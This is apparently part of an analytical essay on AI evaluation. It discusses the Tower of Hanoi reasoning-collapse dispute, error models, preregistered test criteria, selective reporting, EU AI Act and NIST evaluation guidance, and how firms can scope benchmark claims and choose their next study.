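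### What later experiments found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the critics' explanations on a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position where the last one ended. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies working together did worse and had trouble from four disks, often moving back and forth without progress.

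On River Crossing, by contrast, the model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four once the researchers used only solvable puzzles. It also had little trouble when the boat held two, the size Apple had used for its three-pair puzzle. The hardest versions had four or five pairs and a boat for three, and few sequences of moves solve them. Bigger puzzles are therefore not always harder, and failure on the small puzzles was a limit of particular models rather than of reasoning models in general.

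This leaves the Hanoi collapse. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, explain it by small errors that build up. When a model works through a long run of similar symbols, it gives slight weight to symbols that are irrelevant to the current step. These errors add up over the length of the task, and the model produces a wrong symbol once their total crosses a threshold. If $c$ is the length of the task, $r$ the level of noise and $q$ roughly the number of plausible ways to go wrong, the predicted accuracy is the probability that a chi-squared variable with $q$ degrees of freedom is below $q/(rc^2)$. For $q=2$ this becomes

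$$\text{accuracy}=1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

This invented example shows how suddenly such a curve can fall. Both columns start at 99% accuracy with five disks. In one column, every move has the same independent chance of error, and the other uses the formula above.

| Disks | Moves | Same chance of error at every move | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 99% | 99% |
| 6 | 63 | 98% | 67% |
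| 7 | 127 | 96% | 24% |
| 8 | 255 | 92% | 7% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 72% | 0.4% |

The last column looks like a collapse of reasoning at around seven disks, but nothing in the formula changes at that point.

To test the idea, Raju and Netrapalli asked three models for the first $c$ moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They numbered the disks in random order so that the models could not recall memorised solutions, and told the models exactly how to work out which disk to move next. Accuracy still collapsed, following the predicted curve. Across about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, the formula fitted nearly everywhere. It failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the researchers prescribed a method, the formula fitted again.

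A curve with two adjustable parameters can fit data for the wrong reason, and one of the two researchers works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models. Still, their explanation, that models make mistakes while carrying out the method, accounts for why supplying the method changed little, a result that both teams observed and that had puzzled Apple's researchers. If models failed because they couldn't find the method, supplying it should have helped a lot.

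The collapse still occurs in newer models, but at different points. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles at rising levels of difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. Most models failed one logic puzzle from the third level on, but GPT-5 Pro passed every level up to the sixth. The researchers counted an answer as a collapse if it was unreadable or incomplete when the budget ran out, so some of these failures may reflect the budget more than the model.

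### Is the claim about a model or a system?

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that leading models still collapsed on long chains of steps without tools, but remained much more stable when they could write and run code.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got a similar improvement without giving the calculation to a program. Their system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. It asks a language model for one move at a time and discards answers with signs of trouble, such as the wrong format. It then keeps asking until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability $p$, and all wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the right move wins with probability

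$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

If a model gets each move right with probability $p=0.99$, then without voting it would be expected to make a mistake after about 100 moves. Requiring a lead of three votes would give the system a 34% chance of finishing all million moves correctly, and requiring a lead of four would raise that to 99%. These figures assume that errors are independent, which is why discarding suspicious answers matters. The researchers also divided the task into steps themselves, and most real work doesn't come already divided.

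The claim "language models cannot solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks" is therefore false if it covers systems built from language models, though it may still be true of one model writing one long answer. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to study the model's own reasoning, and they compare this to a teacher who makes students integrate by hand. That is reasonable for their question, but an employer who wants the right answer has no reason to exclude tools.

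### Competence and performance

Many people would also fail the puzzle with eight disks, and nobody concludes from a slip at move 40 that a person cannot reason. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a sceptical essay in Communications of the ACM, lists the fact that people fail too as a weakness in Apple's argument, but replies that people invented computers precisely for such long and tedious problems.

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the ability someone has, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. Tiredness or a lapse of memory can spoil performance and leave competence intact. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applies the distinction to AI, arguing that a machine's failure shows a deep difference from people only if both faced comparable constraints. A fair human version of Apple's Tower of Hanoi test might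 have people dictate all 255 moves without touching any disks.

In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin define a capability roughly as something a model would reliably succeed at if it "tried", and they work to make "tried" precise enough to test. On this definition, if a language model continues a question with more questions because nobody has prompted it to answer, that doesn't show that it can't answer. The definition also requires reliable success, so it is stricter than the "at least once" claim.

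One objection is that defenders of any capability claim can use this distinction to dismiss any failure, by blaming the prompt, the budget or the format. In the invoice example, a defender could decide after the sound trial that a capable system would have failed it 80% of the time. The failure would then be equally likely whether or not the system was capable, so the defender's confidence would stay at 70%. If they did this after every failure, no result could lower their confidence.

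Sceptics can also explain away unwelcome results, by appealing to memorisation. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models can make a hundred correct Tower of Hanoi moves but only four in River Crossing because large River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web. That may well be right. But if someone attributes every success to familiar training data and every failure to a lack of reasoning, no result can change their mind.

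The distinction can't be used to defend a claim about reliability in a stated setting, because the claim includes the setting's constraints. If a firm's product cuts answers off after 2,000 tokens, a model that needs 2,550 will fail, however competent it is.

### Does it help to say in advance which failures count?

One remedy is to fix the test and its interpretation before seeing the results. Reynolds works through an invented law firm that wants an AI system to draft research memos, which a lawyer then checks. The firm will accept serious defects in at most 3% of the checked memos. Before opening a set of 200 test files for each type of request, it decides on these rules:

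| Verdict | Rule fixed in advance |
|---|---|
| Supported | The 95% upper limit on the defect rate is below 3%, and no final memo cites a source that can't be found |
| Defeated | The 95% lower limit is above 3%, or at least one such citation remains |
| Unresolved | Anything else |

For memos about termination clauses, one defect in 200 puts the upper limit on the defect rate at 2.35%, which supports the claim. When the firm adds irrelevant cases to the search results, two defects raise the limit to 3.11% and leave the claim unresolved. For memos about notice periods, 18 defects and two untraceable citations refute the claim. The firm can't average the two kinds of memo to change this last result, because it had decided to judge them separately.

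The label "unresolved" keeps people from treating weak evidence as a failure, which matters because the rule is strict. A system with a true defect rate of 1%, well within what the firm accepts, would have only about a 40% chance of passing with 200 files, even if it never produced an untraceable citation. A firm with fewer than 99 files could not support the claim at all, since even a perfect record would leave the upper limit above 3%. Reynolds also points out that people must still make judgements afterwards, such as whether a borderline citation supports the sentence it follows.

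Agreeing on rules in advance would have only partly improved the Apple dispute. If both sides had agreed to use puzzles with known solutions, someone would probably have noticed the impossible ones. But a prediction made in advance does little to settle a dispute if both sides would make it. Utsho and colleagues state beforehand that as puzzles get harder, performance should decline gradually if a model is really reasoning and collapse abruptly if it is matching patterns. However, their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi predicts a steep fall from small errors alone, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. An abrupt collapse therefore doesn't favour either explanation.

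A rigid rule can also be wrong. If Apple's researchers had promised to count every failed puzzle, they would have had to count the impossible ones. Discovering afterwards that a test was faulty is a good reason to disregard it. A good excuse, unlike a bad one, leads to a new prediction that turns out to be right. If the impossible puzzles were the problem, models should do well on solvable ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly did. If long answers were the problem, shorter requests should have fixed the Hanoi failures, but they did not.

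Neither remedy can show whether slips in carrying out a method count as failures of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues think that following logical steps is part of reasoning, while Raju and Netrapalli treat the slips as noise. They largely agree about what the models will do on the next puzzle, so testing more puzzles won't settle their disagreement. The answer matters little to a user who needs 255 correct moves, but it matters for predicting how models will do on problems that require a short, difficult argument rather than a long, easy one.

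### When does a success settle the matter?

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved it, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. This one case is enough to show that an AI system can solve a famous open problem at least once. Mathematicians can check the proof line by line, so the claim holds regardless of how the model found the proof or how many times it had failed before. The case doesn't show how often the model would succeed on other open problems.

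Claims about how a model works are harder to prove with a success, because the model can reach the right answer by a process other than the one claimed. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) set out to refute the claim that language models only reproduce superficial patterns in text. They described invented languages with rules unlike those of familiar ones, and asked models to write or translate without seeing any examples. Following ordinary word patterns would usually lead to a wrong answer, so a right one is much more likely if the model has used the meaning of the instructions.

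The researchers ran each rule 50 times on each of five models or settings. For every rule they report, at least one model clearly followed it, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. The weaker models often did badly, but the claim was that no language model could do it, so it still fails. The researchers do not conclude that models understand language as people do. Their evidence is only as strong as the assumption that surface patterns could not have produced the same answers.

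A discovery in biology is disputed because nobody can check how much the AI system itself contributed. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In The New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), Anthropic said that it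 doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

If the enzyme system is real and new to the published literature, that would prove that people and Claude together can make such a find, but not that Claude can do so with little guidance. An expert could have told the agents where to look and what to look for, and the announcement would have been the same. Complete records of the instructions would help show how much guidance the agents had. A new search, with instructions from someone without the relevant expertise, would help show whether they need an expert's guidance. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do, so their importance was also uncertain.

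### Selected results and unknown numbers of attempts

Published successes seldom come with a list of failed attempts. If a model tried ten famous problems and solved one, its success rate is 10%. If it tried 1,000, the rate is 0.1%. Both results show that the model can solve a famous problem, but a mathematician deciding whether to spend a month's budget on the model would want to know the success rate.

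Many attempts can undermine even an existence claim if the check is unreliable. Suppose a system never makes a real discovery, but reviewers have a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each proposal. After 100 independent proposals, there is a 63% chance that they have accepted at least one. This risk is serious for a molecule that looks good in a simulation but that nobody has made, though it is hardly a concern for a proof that nine mathematicians have verified.

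People also report failures selectively. In the invoice example, a failure in a sound trial cut the buyer's belief from 70% to 13%. Suppose a critic ran 50 such trials and reported only that the system had failed one. A reliable system with a 5% chance of failing each independent trial would fail at least one of 50 about 92% of the time, and an unreliable one almost certainly would. The failure is real, but the buyer's belief should drop only to 68%, because the critic would probably have found one even if the system was reliable.

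Zimmerman and colleagues report results for only some of the 14 rules they are testing. This kind of selection does little to weaken their argument, because if a model follows some unfamiliar rules, the claim that it can't follow any is false, whatever the results for the rest. Selection would be a serious problem if they were estimating how often models follow unfamiliar rules.

### Why sound steps can make an unsound chain

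A benefit claim usually depends on a chain of results, each from a different study. Reynolds calls an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones *projectible* if the evidence justifies it. The term applies to a single inference, not to a whole benchmark. The steps in a chain must also match in respects such as population, conditions and outcome, as the first section explained. Reynolds gives two examples of chains that fail even though every study in them is correct.

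Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in its drafts. These figures don't show that the checked memos are nearly always sound, because neither measures whether the system's search finds the right cases. The benchmark supplied the texts, and the lawyers were looking for invented citations, not missing ones. If the search misses a decisive case in a fifth of requests, a fifth of the final memos are defective even though both percentages are accurate.

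The other failure is harder to notice because the studies do match. One finds that systems with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts, and another finds that reviewers catch 90% of the defects in drafts from those same systems. To combine them, one needs to know how well reviewers do with each system's defects, not just on average. With $B$ for the benchmark score, $D$ for the state of the draft and $Z$ for the final result, the calculation is

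$$P(Z\mid B)=\sum_d P(Z\mid D=d,\,B)\,P(D=d\mid B).$$

The review study gives only $P(Z\mid D)$, without $B$. That is enough if reviewers catch the same share of defects whichever system wrote the draft. To see what can happen if they don't, suppose two systems each write 100 drafts. The system with the higher benchmark score produces 10 defective drafts, and the other produces 30.

| | Higher-scoring system | Lower-scoring system |
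|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 10 | 30 |
| Defects left if reviewers catch 90% from each system | 1 | 3 |
| Defects that reviewers actually catch | 6 | 30 |
| Defects actually left | 4 | 0 |

Reviewers catch 36 of the 40 defects, which is the reported 90%. But the weaker system makes obvious mistakes, such as citing cases that don't exist, while the stronger one leaves out cases that nobody thinks to look for. After review, the stronger system produces the worse memos, even though it has the better score and writes the better drafts. A buyer could discover this only from results broken down by system.

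A stable average score in a new setting can hide a similar problem, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. For a dataset that Reynolds cites, researchers added irrelevant material to benchmark questions and compared the results for 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The average score typically moved by less than 1 percentage point, but scores on individual questions typically moved by nearly 7 percentage points.

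## What should an evaluation say about settings it did not test?

Evaluators can't test every setting, but they can report enough for readers to judge how far a result applies. Readers need to know which system and tasks produced the score, what counted as success, and which important settings the test left out. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but most of the detailed advice on how to test and what to report is voluntary.

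### How people use benchmark scores

*More than Marketing* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. All of them used scores to compare models. In research, a better score was often enough, and one interviewee said a paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark. Product and policy staff also had to know whether the better model was good enough, and they often couldn't determine this from public benchmarks. One software developer reported having "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark.

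Bad scores had more influence than good ones. A sharp drop could send engineers looking for a mistake or even end a project, while a good score mostly led to more testing. Some interviewees built their own benchmarks, and one company checked its models by hand because the improvements it cared about were too subtle for an automatic score to detect. The interviews suggest that scores are more useful to people who guide progress than to people who have to certify that a system is ready, but the sample is small, almost entirely male and from 2024, so it doesn't show how common these habits are.

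### What EU law requires

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. According to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the people who chaired the drafting of the relevant part of the EU's Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

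The Act's duties for these models took effect in August 2025. Under the timetable published then, the European Commission could demand information, access to models or recalls starting on 2 August 2026. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet the duties (European Commission, 2025). Companies can sign it or show in another way that they comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

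Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories' evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Internal validity means that the evidence supports the conclusion within the test itself. Elicitation must also match both the model's expected use and the abilities of people who might misuse it, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises. A signatory that tests a model with a basic harness would therefore not meet this requirement if likely attackers could build a better one.

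Under the Code, evaluation continues after release, and signatories recognise that they must keep checking whether their safeguards work. METR (2025) has written a template for companies that want to follow the Code, with sections on monitoring after release and on updating the model's safety report. Under a later outline by METR (2025), companies name in advance the points during deployment at which they will evaluate again.

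The chapter covers models, not the products that other firms build with them. The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that one of these rules, Article 10, covers assumptions about what a system's data measure and represent. An ordinary coding assistant is not a high-risk system, so a firm that buys one can't count on either set of rules to produce evidence about how it performs on the firm's own code.

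### What NIST advises

NIST released a first draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States and the EU, was still citing that draft in July.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the draft's recommendations. Evaluators should define their objective, design a test with external validity in mind, and qualify the claims they make from the results. The Princeton researchers want them to report reliability too, because two agents with the same score can fail in very different ways. Suppose one agent always solves the same 60% of tasks, and another has a 60% chance on every task. If each attempts every task five times, the first succeeds all five times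 on 60% of tasks and the second on only

$$0.6^5 \approx 8\%.$$

A user can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but can't avoid the second agent's failures this way. The researchers tested 14 models and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly.

The International Network's guidance recommends making test conditions resemble real use as far as is practical and checking automatic scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. It does not explain how to interpret the results, so evaluators who follow it still have to work out how far their scores apply.

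In a pilot, NIST (2025) also compared how three chatbot applications performed with a few fixed prompts, with people who tried to make them fail, and with people who used them for ordinary tasks. Higher scores mean more risk, and the maximum is 10.

| Application | Fixed prompts | People trying to make it fail | People using it normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide that should avoid spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
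| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The fixed prompts showed less risk than normal use did for two applications and more for the third. The last two columns include the testers' own opinions, which fixed prompts can't provide, but the trained annotators' ratings alone show the same pattern. The meal planner may have done badly on the fixed prompts because its eight included a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a request for burgers "the more raw, the better". Ordinary users probably bring up such problems less often. The pilot shows that differences between fixed prompts and normal use can go in either direction, but it had too few prompts and only one application per task, so it can't show how large those differences usually are.

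Methods for checking systems after release are less developed. NIST (2026) reported in March that best practices, validated methods and even shared terms for this work were still emerging. In August it published another draft, which gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

### What researchers propose to record

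For randomised trials, the *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* include a template for stating the result. Researchers fill in the people and tasks, the kind of AI access, the effect with its margin of error, the comparison and the period, and say that anything beyond this scope needs more evidence. METR's first developer trial would read roughly like this:

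> For 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects in early 2025, permission to use AI increased the time per task by an estimated 19% (95% interval 2% to 39%). Applying this estimate to other developers, projects or tools requires more evidence.

The template makes it harder to shorten the finding to "AI slows programmers down". The guidelines also recommend a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects. (The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if AI made no difference.) A rough calculation from METR's interval gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the slowdown, which would not meet this standard. Other requirements include using a fixed model version and checking whether the control group secretly used AI. Nobody has yet tested whether following all 33 guidelines improves research.

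*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes a one-page record for benchmarks of office and technical work. It lists the type of work, the conditions of the test, what the worker has to deliver, and which part of that the score checks. The score often leaves part of the work unchecked. In one task from the coding benchmark APEX-SWE, an agent has to write a script that uploads a list of users. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file with the original list. Hua and colleagues examined 25 of the benchmark's public tasks and found that in 13, work with altered data could pass every test.

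They also propose a rule for requirements that the score doesn't cover. If the instructions or the benchmark's own claim include the requirement, the designers should add a check or narrow the claim. If the requirement comes only from the wider job, the score is still valid, but the designers should say where the score stops applying. The user list is an example of the first case, because the instructions say to upload it. Code review is an example of the second for SWE-bench, which tests only whether a change fixes the problem.

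Mukundan and colleagues are concerned with decisions that affect people's rights or opportunities. Suppose an employer uses a system that accurately predicts how long people stay in a job, and rejects an applicant as lacking diligence because the predicted stay is short. The system's accuracy doesn't support that judgement, because people also leave jobs over bad conditions or better offers. Under their proposal, an institution would write a "Validity Case" covering the claim behind a decision, the evidence for it, the limits of its use, and what happens if the evidence fails, such as restricting the system or reconsidering past decisions. This last part is a useful addition, because most reporting schemes only describe the evidence.

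In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) propose collecting evidence about users through a project called FRAME. It would give thousands of people realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and run the same tasks through scripted chats. Researchers would log how many steps people took and whether they used or ignored the AI, overrode its advice or went back to their old way of working. They would then publish indicators of use, extra work, risk and value to organisations. Comparing people's sessions with the scripted chats could show how much of a problem comes from how people use a system. But the paper describes a plan rather than results, and volunteers doing set tasks may behave differently from employees at work.

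### Rewriting one claim

The claim "The model resolves 60% of software issues" leaves out nearly everything a buyer would need to know. The fuller version below uses SWE-bench Verified, but the model, harness and result are invented.

| Part of the claim | What the evaluator would write |
|---|---|
| System | Model X, May 2026 version, without internet access |
| Harness | Agent Y, version 2, which can edit files and run programs; one attempt per issue, with a limit of 1 million tokens |
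| Task source | 500 clearly described issues from 12 public Python projects; the model may have seen some of the fixes in training |
| Scoring standard | The change passes all of the benchmark's tests; nobody reviewed the code |
| Result | 300 of 500 issues |
| Period | June 2026; the claim does not cover later versions |
| Untested settings | Other languages, private code, vague requests, review by a project's maintainers, time saved for staff |
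| What would overturn it | Signs that the agent looked up the published fixes, or fewer than about 270 passes when someone repeats the test |

The figure of 270 allows for chance variation. If every issue had an independent 60% chance of success, two runs would rarely differ by more than about 30 issues. A smaller drop would therefore be weak evidence against the claim.

The claim becomes: "In June 2026, the May version of Model X, using Agent Y, passed the tests for 300 of 500 selected issues from 12 public Python projects, with one attempt at each." A poor result on a firm's Java code wouldn't contradict this version, but it would be evidence against the original claim. An evaluation can't list every untested setting, so the evaluator should choose those that matter to likely users and where there is some reason to expect a different result.

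A firm that wants to use the model needs a second claim about its own work. If fixing a fault by hand takes 60 minutes, and briefing the system and checking its attempt take 15, the break-even acceptance rate is 25% by the formula from the first section. The firm's claim might be "our reviewers will accept at least 25% of the system's fixes to our Java code". It could agree to drop the claim if reviewers accept fewer than 25 of 100 fixes in a test. Such a result wouldn't prove that the true rate is below 25%, but it would make not buying the system the better choice.

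### Choosing the next study

A study is worth paying for if it could change a decision and the expected benefit of that change exceeds the study's cost. Suppose the firm has 4,000 faults a year and pays developers $100 an hour. METR's merge study suggests halving the 60% score, so the firm's best guess is that its reviewers will accept 30%. It considers 15%, 30% and 45% equally likely.

| Fixes that reviewers accept | Time saved per fault | Value per year |
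|---|---|---|
| 15% | −6 minutes | −$40,000 |
| 30% | 3 minutes | $20,000 |
| 45% | 12 minutes | $80,000 |

Ignoring the price of the system, buying it is worth $20,000 a year on average, so without more evidence the firm should buy. If it knew the true acceptance rate, it could avoid the $40,000 loss in the one case out of three where buying is a mistake. In general, if $a$ is the decision, $\theta$ the unknown acceptance rate and $U$ the resulting value, perfect information is worth

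$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a U(a,\theta)\big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[U(a,\theta)\big].$$

For this firm, a study of the acceptance rate is worth at most $33,300 − $20,000, or about $13,300, over the first year.

| Next study | Assumed cost | Could it change the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the benchmark | $500 | Hardly; the score would have to fall below 50% |
| Try the system on 100 of the firm's old faults and have its reviewers judge the fixes | $3,000 | Yes |
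| Run a randomised trial with the firm's developers | $60,000 | Yes, and it would measure time saved directly |

The test on old faults is the best choice. With only 100 faults it would sometimes give the wrong answer, but it would still be worth about $12,500, roughly four times its cost. As in METR's study, the firm should mix in some fixes written by people and hide which ones came from AI. It can also record how long each check takes, since the calculation depends on the 15-minute figure.

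The trial costs more than the firm could gain from knowing the acceptance rate. It would make more sense for a company with 40,000 faults a year, because the same information would be worth about $133,000 to that company. A smaller firm might also need a trial if it doubts its developers would use the system well, because the test on old faults can't measure that. If the firm has already signed a contract it can't cancel, none of these studies is worth paying for to inform this decision.

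### Cost, delay, privacy and models that change

Stating what a test left out takes little effort, but full trials are expensive, and the *Principles and Guidelines* acknowledge that some research teams will struggle to meet their requirements. They don't offer a reduced version, because a strength in one part of a study can't make up for a flaw in another. Instead, they suggest lowering the cost with ready-made forms, sample-size calculators, and training. FRAME would share the cost among sponsors, although its results might describe a typical firm in the industry better than any particular firm.

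Trials also take time, and a developer may not want to delay a release for months. It could instead run quick tests before release and gather evidence from real use afterwards, as expected under the Code. This is reasonable when the developer can fix or withdraw a faulty product before it does much harm, which it cannot do with downloadable models. This approach also depends on the monitoring methods that NIST considers immature.

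Evidence from real use can expose patients, employees or trade secrets. FRAME would avoid this by using invented tasks and not identifying participants, but invented tasks are less like real use. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to publish full transcripts, because these can reveal problems that a score doesn't show. In a customer service benchmark, transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation. Benchmark transcripts contain no real customers, so evaluators can usually publish them and release only totals from real use. Outsiders then can't check those totals by reading transcripts, which is a reason to let an independent auditor see the records.

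Companies often replace a model before a trial of it ends. The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend recording versions and watching for changes, but concede that this doesn't solve the problem. Some findings may still hold after the model is replaced, such as how long developers take to check a fix or whether they use the system at all. But these can also change if the new model's mistakes are harder to spot. Whenever the vendor replaces the model, the firm in the example could repeat its test on the same 100 faults for about $3,000, substituting new faults for any whose fixes have become public.
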